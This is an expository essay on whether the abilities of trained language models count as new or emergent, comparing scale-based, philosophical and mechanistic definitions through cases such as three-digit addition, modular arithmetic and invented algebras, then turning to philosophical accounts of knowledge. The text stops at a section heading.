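# Are the abilities of trained AI models new? Emergence, compression, knowledge and the evidence

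## What is being asked when a model's ability is called new

A trained AI model may be able to add long numbers, write working programs or prove a theorem, although nobody programmed it to and earlier or smaller models failed. Researchers disagree about whether such abilities are new or are recombinations of parts that were already in the model or in the text it was trained on. The dispute is mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers borrow the word "emergence" from the study of complex systems, where it describes properties of a whole that are hard to foresee from its parts.

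To call an ability new is to compare it with something else, and people who argue about models often don't say what that is. The possible comparisons depend on how a model is made.

### How a language model is made

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities with a very long formula, whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a model can have from millions to over a trillion parameters, and they start out random.

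Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually follows at each point. The size of the error is the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given the tokens before it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one eighth gives 2.08, and a probability of one gives zero. A model with an average loss of 2.08 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The backpropagation algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss. The computer makes these changes and repeats the process on more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always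 the token that comes next in it.

During pretraining, the model always predicts from the true preceding text. In use, it continues from its own output, so an early mistake in a long calculation stays in the text it uses to compute the rest.

This procedure includes nothing specific to arithmetic or grammar. Engineers choose the layout of the formula and the training algorithm, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its explainer on emergent abilities that no programmer enters the fact that apples grow on trees, yet trained models learn it.

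"Scale" means the number of parameters and the amounts of text and computation used in training. As developers increase all three, the loss falls smoothly enough for them to forecast it from smaller models. Scores on individual tasks change less regularly, and much of the dispute began with this irregularity.

Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a working model that anyone with the file can test later. The model at the end of pretraining is the base model. It continues text and does little else reliably; given a question, it may produce more questions. All training after that is post-training, which has two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model questions with good answers from outside the model and lower the loss on those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers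 to a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a simple checker that returns +1 or −1. Because the reward acts on answers the model already produces, if every answer in the batch is wrong, the checker's scores don't show what a right one would look like.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI for which all of this is public. The models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages followed, one of which used 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics and code. For the larger model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The team released the intermediate checkpoints along with the data.

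The 100-billion-token stage of Olmo 3's training included instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The base model has therefore already been trained on some of the material that its later abilities are supposed to come from, which complicates any comparison of the model before and after post-training.

### New compared with what

Suppose a seven-year-old girl has learned to add single digits and to carry. She then adds 4,738 and 2,594 and gets 7,332, though she has never added numbers this long before. This is new compared with what she could do last month, and her little brother, who has learned less, can't do it. It is only partly new compared with her lessons, because her teacher showed her every digit sum and the rule for carrying, though not in this order. If the teacher had worked this exact sum on the board, it wouldn't be new compared with her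 lessons at all. Compared with human knowledge, it is centuries old. These answers can all be correct because each depends on a different comparison.

The same four comparisons are open to anyone who studies a model, and each has its own difficulty.

The little brother corresponds to a smaller model. Developers train models of several sizes on similar text and give them all the same test. But a small model may score no better than random guessing, which could mean that it has a weak ability or none. Ettinger and colleagues had this problem when they tried to use experiments on small models to guide the design of Olmo 3, and they had to devise substitute measures that still showed a difference.

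Comparing a model with itself earlier in training requires checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their final post-trained versions. For three of them (OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B), it also follows the change stage by stage, because the developers had released the intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 3 7B was trained further along separate lines, including one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. An ability might be new in one line and missing from another. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether a change was sudden. CSET gives the example of a professional basketball player, who has skills he lacked at age five but gained them through small improvements that added up.

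Checking whether an ability is new relative to the training data requires access to that data, which most commercial developers do not publish. It also requires deciding what counts as being in the data. Someone who says "it was in the data" could mean that the data included the exact test question, the same method applied to other numbers, or only the separate steps, scattered over thousands of documents. Testers call the first case contamination and try to prevent it.

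The most demanding way to judge whether a model's ability is new is to compare it with what humans already know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was a large improvement on earlier models, but it added no theorem to mathematics, because the people who set Olympiad problems already have solutions to them.

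Even when the comparison is named, "could not do it before" is incomplete. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that what a model can do depends on the base model, how one samples and judges its answers, and how much compute one is willing to use. For example, a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on one of the next hundred.

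### Four cases

Four tasks return throughout the sections that follow. They differ mainly in which comparisons they allow.

The oldest case is the addition of three-digit numbers, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. The model gets a question in plain words, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with each number picked at random from 0 to 999, so there are a million possible questions. In some runs the prompt includes a few solved sums, but the model's parameters stay fixed. The researchers gave the same test to models of different sizes. They also searched the training text for the test problems, once with a plus sign and once with the word "plus". This case therefore allows comparison with smaller models and, roughly, with the training data. The second comparison is rough because a search for those two forms would miss a sum set out in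 a column.

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. When a total reaches 113 or more, one subtracts 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks from scratch on this one task. Each number enters as a bare label, and nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, over 40,000 passes, and were tested on the rest. All the training data are known, and the network is small enough for researchers to examine how it works. Yet "not in the training data" is ambiguous even here. If the training pairs were a random sample, about three in ten of the test pairs appeared in training with the two numbers in the opposite order. Whether 5 plus 7 is new to a network that has trained on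 7 plus 5 depends partly on what the network has learned about order.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, built a task whose parts can be trained separately from the whole. They made up four small algebras so that no model could have seen the problems in its pretraining text. In one algebra, an element is a row of three letters, each standing for a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z). Two rows are combined by adding the numbers in each position, starting again at A after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other three algebras involve coded steps forward and back, knitting instructions, and turns of a Rubik's cube; in the last two, the order of the elements matters. The researchers trained existing models with reinforcement learning on single operations only, using 3,200 problems for each algebra. They then tested the models on 800 problems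 requiring chains of two to five operations. The chains of five matter most here, and solving one means combining six elements correctly.

This design allows a close comparison of a model with its earlier self. The Llama and Gemma models that the paper calls "base" were base models only in the sense that they came before this experiment. Their developers had already tuned them to follow instructions.

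The last case is an answer to an open mathematical problem, one with no known solution. The model is given the problem and must produce a proof, a construction or a counterexample, which experts or a proof-checking program then verify. If no published solution exists, the model cannot have copied one. But a proof may follow by routine steps from a published lemma, or the result may already be in the literature under another name. Before calling the answer new, someone has to search the literature as well as check that the answer is correct.

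### Two claims to test

One view is that the dispute over whether an ability is new is only about words. It holds that the two sides have different comparisons or definitions in mind, and that they would have nothing left to argue about once they spelled these out. In the algebra task, for example, suppose a model could solve each operation on its own before training but no chain of five, and can solve both afterwards. One researcher might call solving the chains a new ability because the model couldn't do it before, while another might call it old skills made reliable. If they expect the same result from every further test, they disagree only about the label.

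The opposing claim is that some of the dispute is about facts. Suppose the second researcher adds that the earlier model would also have solved the chains if given ten thousand tries, and the first disagrees. They now expect different results from a test that someone can run. They might also disagree about whether training gave the network a different way of computing the answer or only made each step more accurate, and they could investigate that too.

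The published positions mix the two kinds of disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe a field split over whether reinforcement learning gives models "genuinely new capabilities" or brings out latent ones. They side with the first view, relying on a definition under which a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. A reader can accept all their measurements but reject that definition. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the field in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition of an emergent ability.

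Whether a model's abilities are new determines how far forecasters can trust a trend. If large models do things that results from smaller models give no sign of, forecasters will miss those things by extending the trend. According to CSET, researchers who made predictions in 2021 badly underestimated how models would score on certain tasks in 2022, but the predictions they made a year later were much more accurate.

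People who test models have a related worry, because failing a test seldom shows that a model lacks an ability. After some models had finished training, users discovered that asking them to "think step by step" made them much better at mathematics, with no change to their parameters. The poor results in earlier tests were partly due to the prompts. If post-training also brings out abilities that the base model already had, more thorough testing of the base model could have revealed them. But if post-training creates new abilities, no test of the base model would have found them, and testers have to start again after every stage of training.

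## Competing definitions of emergence, and when a dispute is only verbal

AI researchers took the word "emergence" from physics and biology, where people use it to compare a whole with its parts. They call wetness emergent, for example, because a glass of water is wet but a single water molecule is not. AI researchers often use the word for a different comparison, such as between a large model and a smaller one, or between a model and the same model earlier in training. Some of their arguments are with people who still use it to compare a whole with its parts.

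### Wholes and parts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the general notion of emergence combines dependence with autonomy. A traffic jam depends entirely on cars, yet it can move backwards along a motorway while its cars move forwards. The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" gave scientists a slogan for this idea. In a passage that Berti and colleagues quote in their survey, he argues that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity, and that scientists have to study these properties directly even when they know how a few particles behave.

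McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that runs from physics to sociology, counts a property of a system as emergent if the individual parts lack it. Shininess is emergent because a single gold atom isn't shiny. Mass and volume are not, because the whole just has the sum of what the parts have. By this definition, a jump in a graph is neither necessary for novelty nor proof of it. When water boils, its density drops abruptly, yet McKenzie points out that liquid and gas differ only in degree, and that varying pressure and temperature together can turn one into the other without any abrupt change. Glasses, by contrast, acquire new properties gradually as they cool.

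In *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), David Chalmers warned that people use the word "emergence" for two different concepts. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level it arises from. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level.

Strong emergence is easy to rule out for trained models, because anyone with a network's fixed parameters and enough time could calculate the probability it gives to every next token. CSET sets strong definitions aside in a note because they "certainly do not apply to deep learning". Calling a model's ability emergent therefore doesn't mean that it can't be explained.

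Weak emergence in Chalmers's sense does apply, but it depends on whose expectations are used. An ability could stop being emergent as soon as a well-informed person predicted it. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a definition that avoids this problem. He calls a state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rules only by simulating the system. The usual example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. The rules are fully known, but for many starting patterns nobody knows a quicker way to find the thousandth step than to go through the 999 before it.

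Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, suggests that, similarly, one has to carry out a neural network's training run to learn which abilities it will produce. This seems right as a description of current practice, but it doesn't make the abilities special. Bedau himself, as CSET quotes him, called emergence "the rule rather than the exception".

Even the label "weak" has no fixed meaning. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) uses it for any emergence compatible with a wholly physical world, whether or not it is surprising.

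### Small models and large ones

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also start from Anderson. They adopt a general definition from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which emergence occurs when quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. For language models, they narrow this to any ability "not present in smaller models but [...] present in larger models". They conclude that extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict such an ability. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

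A small model is not a part of a large one, so Wei and colleagues' definition no longer compares a whole with its parts. Its advantage is that it doesn't count every ability as emergent. It excludes three kinds that Wei and colleagues pointed out during the public review of their paper, in remarks that Havlík quotes: the many abilities that improve smoothly with scale, some that get worse, and others that never rise above chance in any model.

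The inference marked by "therefore" is the weak point. Suppose that small models get none of a hundred sums right and a large one gets eighty, so the ability is absent in the small models and present in the large one. The small models may still have been giving steadily higher probabilities to each correct digit, and a forecaster who tracked those probabilities might have predicted the change. Scale-based emergence requires both that small models lack the ability and that forecasts fail to predict it, and researchers have to establish each claim separately.

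Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on which models exist. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, because a model trained on better data might gain the ability at a smaller size. Havlík goes further with a thought experiment in which developers have only ever built very large models, all of which can add. Nobody would have seen a small model fail, so addition would not count as emergent, even though the large models would be the same as they are now.

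Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Wei and colleagues come close to this definition when they remark that the tasks they discuss are "not explicitly included in pre-training". Which abilities qualify depends on what "explicitly" means. The only explicit goal of pretraining is to predict the next token, so on a strict reading every other ability qualifies, from spelling to chess. On a looser reading, developers have trained a model to add if its text contained worked sums, because training on each sum made the right digits more probable. The arithmetic of Olmo 3, whose developers added a large share of mathematics late in pretraining, would then not be emergent.

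This definition can also apply where the scale-based one can't. If a model trains only on single operations in an invented algebra and then solves chains of five, it has done something nobody explicitly trained it to do. But the experiment includes no smaller model, so it can't show whether the ability meets Wei and colleagues' definition. The various definitions of emergence conflict, since the same ability can meet one and fail another. Havlík regards them as aspects of a single phenomenon rather than as rivals, which would be fine if people used them as signs of that phenomenon and not as definitions.

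### New variables inside the network

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that both usages have lost what made the word useful to scientists. They say emergence requires coarse-graining, which means replacing a great many detailed variables with a few new ones that still predict what the system does. Forecasting a flow of water molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of each one, but fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure instead. These quantities are said to "screen off" the molecules, because adding details about individual molecules would improve the forecast by almost nothing.

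In a language model, the parameters and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) correspond to the molecules. Suppose someone found that a handful of internal quantities, perhaps including one that tracks the carried digit, predicted a model's answers to three-digit sums without reference to anything else in the network. Krakauer and colleagues would count that as evidence of emergence, but not a high score or a sudden rise in the score. They compare a sudden rise to a computer program that fails until the programmer adds the last loop and then works, and they see no reason to call the program's improvement emergence.

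They list five conditions and hold that the term typically applies when at least some of them are met. One is scaling, where adding more of the same components produces a new organisation with a shorter description. They give double descent as a false example of this. In double descent, a network's error on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Some researchers took this pattern for emergence, although ordinary linear regression also shows it under the right conditions.

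Criticality is a rapid change that occurs when a control variable passes a threshold, as when water freezes. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the jumps in language models are of this kind, because temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" stands for a vast body of interdependent text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. In that work, the peak in the double-descent curve coincides with a change in the statistics of what the network has learned, from an exponential pattern to one with no characteristic scale. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability.

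The compression condition requires the network to hold a shorter representation of its data and use it to make better predictions. They suggest a possible example, Othello-GPT, a network that trained on lists of moves in a board game and appeared to form an internal picture of the board, but they think the evidence is insufficient. A related condition, novel bases, requires the network to find a small set of internal elements from which it can rebuild a wide range of data, much as a screen makes all its colours from three. Generalization means that what the system acquired for one task also serves for different ones, as when the brain's spatial maps also handle non-spatial information.

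It isn't clear how many of these conditions are enough. In one place Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for cases that meet one or more of the five. In another they require, at minimum, that someone identify the coarse-grained variables. A model that carried its skill over to very different tasks would meet the generalization condition, and so the first rule, even if nobody had identified its coarse-grained variables as the second requires. The most workable reading is that the internal variables are required and the five conditions are kinds of evidence for them. Berti and colleagues read the paper this way in the latest revision of their survey. They ask whether a compact mechanism tracks an ability, whether altering the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism screens off the parameters. They report that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued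 have not been tested by this standard.

The standard can also clash with Bedau's. Suppose researchers analyse the network that does clock arithmetic and find a short rule that predicts its answers. Krakauer and colleagues would count the rule in favour of emergence, but on a strict reading of Bedau it counts against emergence, because anyone with the rule can get the answers without simulating the network.

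### Can training produce emergence?

A snowflake gets its shape from simple molecules that all follow the same rules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex structure comes out of simple ingredients. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems. They take in large amounts of structure from a complex environment, and training or experience adjusts each component individually. A language model is trained on grammar books, proofs and worked sums, so any complexity in its behaviour may have come straight from the text. Behaviour alone is therefore weaker evidence of emergence in a language model than in a snowflake, which is their main reason for wanting to examine the model's internal workings.

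They go further and write that if extensive training "programs" a property into a system, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, and nobody designed, trained or selected it to do so. People seldom call engineered systems emergent, because engineers design and train them to produce the behaviour they want.

This seems to conflict with the paper's own table of emergent phenomena in knowledge-in systems. The table lists ants that find food efficiently by leaving chemical trails, birds that avoid obstacles as a flock, cells in the visual system that respond to contrast between a spot and its surroundings, and networks that recover a whole memory from a damaged fragment. According to the caption, evolution or learning produced the local mechanisms in every case. If a behaviour doesn't count as emergent because training shaped it toward a target,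 then the ants' foraging shouldn't count either, because natural selection shaped it in the same way.

Krakauer and colleagues could reply that the caption concerns the local mechanisms, while the remark about programming concerns the global property. Evolution gave each bird a tendency to keep close to its neighbours without hitting them, but nothing specified the path of the flock, which results from many birds doing this at once. A language model might be different, because training compares its final output with the right answer and adjusts every parameter accordingly.

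However, the defence fails for Krakauer and colleagues' own favoured example. They call the capability of Guth and Ménard's networks emergent, even though the networks were training on a given task when their internal organisation changed. The clock arithmetic network raises the same difficulty. It trained only on addition modulo 113, so its behaviour was as thoroughly "programmed" as it could be. Yet if it has found a compact method that works on pairs it never saw, it could meet the conditions for compression, novel bases and generalization. The remark contradicts the rest of the framework if it is read as a rule for excluding cases. It is best read as a warning that when a system has trained on a behaviour, the behaviour alone shows little about what is inside the system.

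### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a model can have emergent capabilities without having emergent intelligence. Intelligence in their sense means doing more with less, by adapting a few compact ideas to many problems. A pocket calculator has efficient methods for many problems, but it can't recognize that two of them are alike or adapt one into a third. People can do this, as when physicists use the same inverse-square law to describe gravity, electric force and the fading of sound. Under that law, an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Krakauer and colleagues grant that language models show emergent capability at best, and consider emergent intelligence unproven.

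They support the distinction with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people learned pairs of arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, came to represent the hidden structure of the task. People who received a verbal explanation developed the same representation in minutes. They say nobody has shown anything similar in a language model.

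Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "intelligent". Someone may reasonably call a system intelligent because of what it can solve, however much electricity and however many parameters it needs. But researchers can investigate whether a model reuses a few internal concepts across many problems. Krakauer and colleagues see little reason to expect intelligence, because developers have trained enormous models to do well on benchmarks. The paper falls short of its own standard here, because it relies on how developers trained the models instead of the internal evidence it demands from everyone else.

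### When every ability counts

Havlík agrees that a graph of scores is the wrong place to look for emergence, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. He thinks their abilities are plainly emergent, like the properties of other complex dynamical systems. His example is a network that learns to recognise cats, even in pictures it has never seen. The ability is spread across the parameters and belongs to the network as a whole, not to any single neuron or layer, and for Havlík that is enough to call it emergent.

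He also points out that training is sensitive to its starting parameters. In an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, changing one of them by about one part in ten billion could have as much effect as choosing all of them again. As with the weather, tiny differences grow until detailed forecasts fail, so nobody can predict the final parameters of a training run in detail. But this doesn't by itself make an ability unpredictable. Two networks with different parameters may both recognise cats, just as two summers with different daily weather may both be warm.

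From this position Havlík dismisses much of the debate about measurement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in 2023 that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under smoother measures. Havlík replies that changing the measure doesn't change the fact that the model acquired the ability, and that it would be unfortunate if emergence depended on how steep a curve looked. He also rejects the view that the examples in a prompt deserve credit for an ability rather than the model. At the level of neurons, he argues, examples, instructions and questions are all patterns of input, so he sees no basis for crediting one kind of input instead of the network that processes it.

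Havlík's reply succeeds against anyone who concludes from a smooth curve that nothing new has appeared. But Schaeffer and colleagues were disputing the claim that the new abilities were unpredictable, and the reply does not refute their argument. A model can have abilities that no single neuron has even if forecasters predicted all of them.

His definition also has a drawback, because it covers every ability a network has and so cannot separate one from another. CSET uses the word just as broadly in part of its explainer, where every ability that a network attains is emergent because people designed only its simple structure and the training algorithm. This sense does separate neural networks from cars and conventional programs, whose designers can say what each part is for. But if completing "once upon a" is as emergent as proving a theorem, then calling the proof emergent adds no information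 about the proof. CSET avoids the problem by keeping this sense apart from the one about sudden changes with scale.

Clock arithmetic makes the differences easy to see, because people who agree on everything known about that network can still give different verdicts.

| What "emergent" means | Is the network's clock arithmetic emergent? |
|---|---|
| Nobody could deduce it from the parts, even in principle | No. Anyone with the parameters can calculate every answer. |
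| One can derive it only by simulation | Yes, until someone finds a rule that predicts the answers without running the network. |
| Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | Undecided without comparable networks of other sizes. |
| Nobody explicitly trained the network for it | No. The network trained on nothing else. |
| A few internal variables predict the behaviour | It depends on what researchers find inside. |
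| It belongs to the whole and to no single neuron | Yes, as with practically any ability of any network. |

### Taking the word away

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to tell whether such people disagree about anything except the word. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it, since the squirrel faces him throughout.

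For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. He tests for this by banning the term and having the parties restate their disagreement in other words. If they can find no sentence they still disagree about, the dispute was probably verbal. Suppose two people argue about whether free will is possible in a world where earlier events determine every choice. If they stop using the phrase "free will" and still disagree about whether anyone in that world is morally responsible, the dispute is probably real, although "morally responsible" may need to be banned too. If they agree on how much responsibility is possible and differ only on whether that much is enough to be called "free will", the dispute was about the name.

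Whether a dispute is only verbal depends on the people disagreeing as well as on the sentence they disagree about. A dispute over "Addition is an emergent ability" might be verbal between two researchers who agree on the facts about the network, and factual between two who don't.

A verbal dispute can still have consequences. Chalmers notes that lawyers may have to settle what counts as murder before they can settle a case. The word "emergent" has also had some political importance. CSET reports that, after critics objected to all-or-nothing scoring, the US House Science Committee described the work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The critics had claimed only that better measures would make gains in ability look smooth and predictable, but a reader could easily take the committee's phrase to mean that larger models don't gain abilities that smaller ones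 lack.

The disagreement between Havlík and Krakauer and colleagues is a good test case for the method, although they don't reply to each other by name. They would disagree about the sentence "three-digit addition is an emergent ability of large language models". Havlík's argument commits him to accepting it, while Krakauer and colleagues would say that nobody has established it.

Without the word "emergence", Havlík's claim is roughly that the network as a whole can add, that none of its neurons can, and that nobody could have worked this out from a description of the neurons. Krakauer and colleagues' claim is that nobody has yet found a few variables inside the network that predict its sums and make the rest of the detail unnecessary. Each side could accept most of what the other claims. To that extent the dispute was verbal, and Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*,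 observes that the right response to such a dispute would be to declare it over.

Part of the dispute is more than verbal, though. Havlík holds that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce how a network generalises from a detailed account of its neurons, so he expects little from attempts to explain abilities mechanically. Krakauer and colleagues would use the word "emergence" only where there is an explanation of roughly this kind. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because researchers might discover the right variables by experiment without deducing them from the neurons. Physicists had laws for the pressure and temperature of gases before they had a theory of molecules. But if someone used a network's parameters to derive how it adds, Havlík would be wrong about a matter of fact.

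Several questions about three-digit addition survive the loss of the word, and evidence could bear on all of them:

- Do a few internal variables predict the model's answers, and could anyone derive those variables from its parameters?
- If an experimenter changes the variables, do the answers change in the way the explanation predicts?
- Did the variables form when the scores rose, or were they there earlier?
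- Does the model succeed on sums unlike those in its training text, or does it rely on memorised examples and shortcuts?
- Could a forecaster with results from smaller models alone have predicted the scores of the larger one?
- Does the model use the same variables for other tasks, such as working out dates?

Some of the words in these questions, such as "can", may also need defining. Two testers might read the same results and disagree about whether a model can add three-digit numbers, because one is satisfied with a single correct answer in a hundred attempts and the other wants ninety.

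## Knowledge: whether a model already knows what it could derive

"Know" needs defining as much as "can" does. Suppose a model is trained on two made-up facts, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Someone then asks where Russ's spouse was born. If holding both facts counts as already knowing the answer, then answering correctly is nothing new. If it doesn't, the model has worked something out. Which is true depends on which of several reasonable definitions of knowing we use. Experiments have also found that a model can hold a fact in a form it can repeat but not use.

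### Five definitions

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that researchers can apply them to a language model. Its example is the fact that platypuses are mammals, which Fierro and colleagues tested on Meta's Llama-3. According to Llama-3's answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals do not lay eggs. The paper gives verdicts under three of the definitions. The table's verdicts under the other two, Williamson's and Zagzebski's, follow from what the paper says about testing them.

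| Philosopher | What the model needs in order to know a fact | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| Crispin Sartwell | The fact is true and the model believes⁺ it (a strict form of belief). | No. Its answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals. |
| Robert Nozick | The fact is true, and the model believes it and has a justification. | Yes. It can explain the answer step by step. |
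| Timothy Williamson | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank". | Yes, if the bank is whatever the model asserts. Unknown, if the bank is a separate component. |
| Linda Zagzebski | The fact is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth. | Unknown. Nobody has an agreed test. |
| J. L. Austin | The model probably believes the fact and its relevant consequences, and these are true. | Yes. The rule about eggs is right for nearly all mammals. |

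In this scheme, a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. Belief⁺ also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that implies the statement is false. These two requirements come from Sartwell's view that a belief exists only as part of a system of beliefs. Llama-3 does not meet the second requirement.

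That verdict seems harsh, because a zoologist might have given the same short answers. People say "mammals don't lay eggs" as a rule with exceptions, and in its longer explanation, Llama-3 described platypuses as belonging to a group of egg-laying mammals.

Some of the attributions are imprecise. Nozick is best known for an account of knowledge that replaces justification with a requirement that the belief track the truth, so that the person would not hold it if it were false. Williamson argues that nobody can analyse knowledge into belief plus other conditions, which doesn't imply that a head or a network contains a store of known facts.

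Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Zagzebski's definition was the most popular among the philosophers, with 62 per cent agreeing. 49 per cent of philosophers disagreed with Sartwell's definition, while 52 per cent of computer scientists agreed with it. But the survey left out the requirement that one believe all the consequences, so it doesn't show what either group thinks of belief⁺.

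### Everything that follows

Belief⁺ requires more than any person could manage. In standard logic, "Paris is the capital of France" implies every logical truth, because there is no possible situation in which Paris is the capital and a logical truth is false. Taken literally, belief⁺ in any claim about Paris therefore requires believing every theorem of logic.

Logicians call a body of knowledge closed under deduction if it includes everything that follows from its contents. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) shows how easily one ends up with closure. He treated a person as knowing something if it is true in every situation compatible with what that person knows. Knowledge of this kind obeys the rule

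$$\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$$

where □φ means that the person knows φ. Anyone who knows a statement, and knows that it implies a second one, also knows the second. Since the theory credits everyone with all logical truths, including those about what implies what, everyone knows all the consequences of whatever they know. This is the problem of logical omniscience. A child who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can always force a win, which no one has yet worked out.

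Many philosophers prefer a weaker principle, that someone who knows the premises and competently deduces the conclusion comes to know it. If knowledge is closed in the strong sense, a derivation never gives the reasoner new knowledge, but if only the weaker principle holds, the derivation is what produces the knowledge. Nozick rejected closure altogether. In his account, a woman can know that she has hands without knowing that she isn't a bodiless brain fed with illusions, even though having hands entails not being a bodiless brain.

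In the 1970s Hintikka named a related puzzle the "scandal of deduction". On a standard theory, the information in a statement consists of the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out no possibilities that the premises left open, so it adds no information, yet mathematicians learn things from proofs. One response is to measure how much information a statement gives a reasoner with limited time. This approach is related to the mathematics of compression.

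In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished a system's explicit beliefs, which are those it holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from them. The model that trained on the facts about Russ and Hay has an implicit belief about where Russ's spouse was born, and it may or may not have an explicit one. But implicit belief is far too broad to settle what is new. By this standard, a file containing the axioms of arithmetic would count as already knowing every theorem that anyone could prove from them. No proof would be new to anyone who accepted its axioms either, and few mathematicians would accept that about their own work.

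### Knowing how to add

A model that can add three-digit numbers may have a procedure for adding rather than a million separate facts about sums. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case. He reasoned that consulting a fact can itself be done well or badly, so if acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, that consulting would require consulting another fact, and so on without end.

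Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a woman who knows how to swim knows that a particular way of moving is a way for her to swim, and she grasps this in a practical way. They also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play.

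An example from *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, helps to classify learned procedures. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*² and scores 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. The second program can also answer for times that nobody has measured, because it holds a method for producing answers rather than a table of facts.

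A learned procedure for addition is like the second program, and it counts as knowing how. Ryle would probably also want some flexibility, such as correcting mistakes, but unlike Stanley and Williamson, he wouldn't require the network to know any fact about its method. Philosophers usually take knowing a fact to involve believing it, and Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs.

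This gives a sensible way to describe an ordinary sum. A model with a general procedure for addition already knew how to add 48 and 76 before anyone asked. It had no explicit belief that the answer is 124 until it did the calculation, so the answer was new even though the model already had the procedure.

### One fact in two directions

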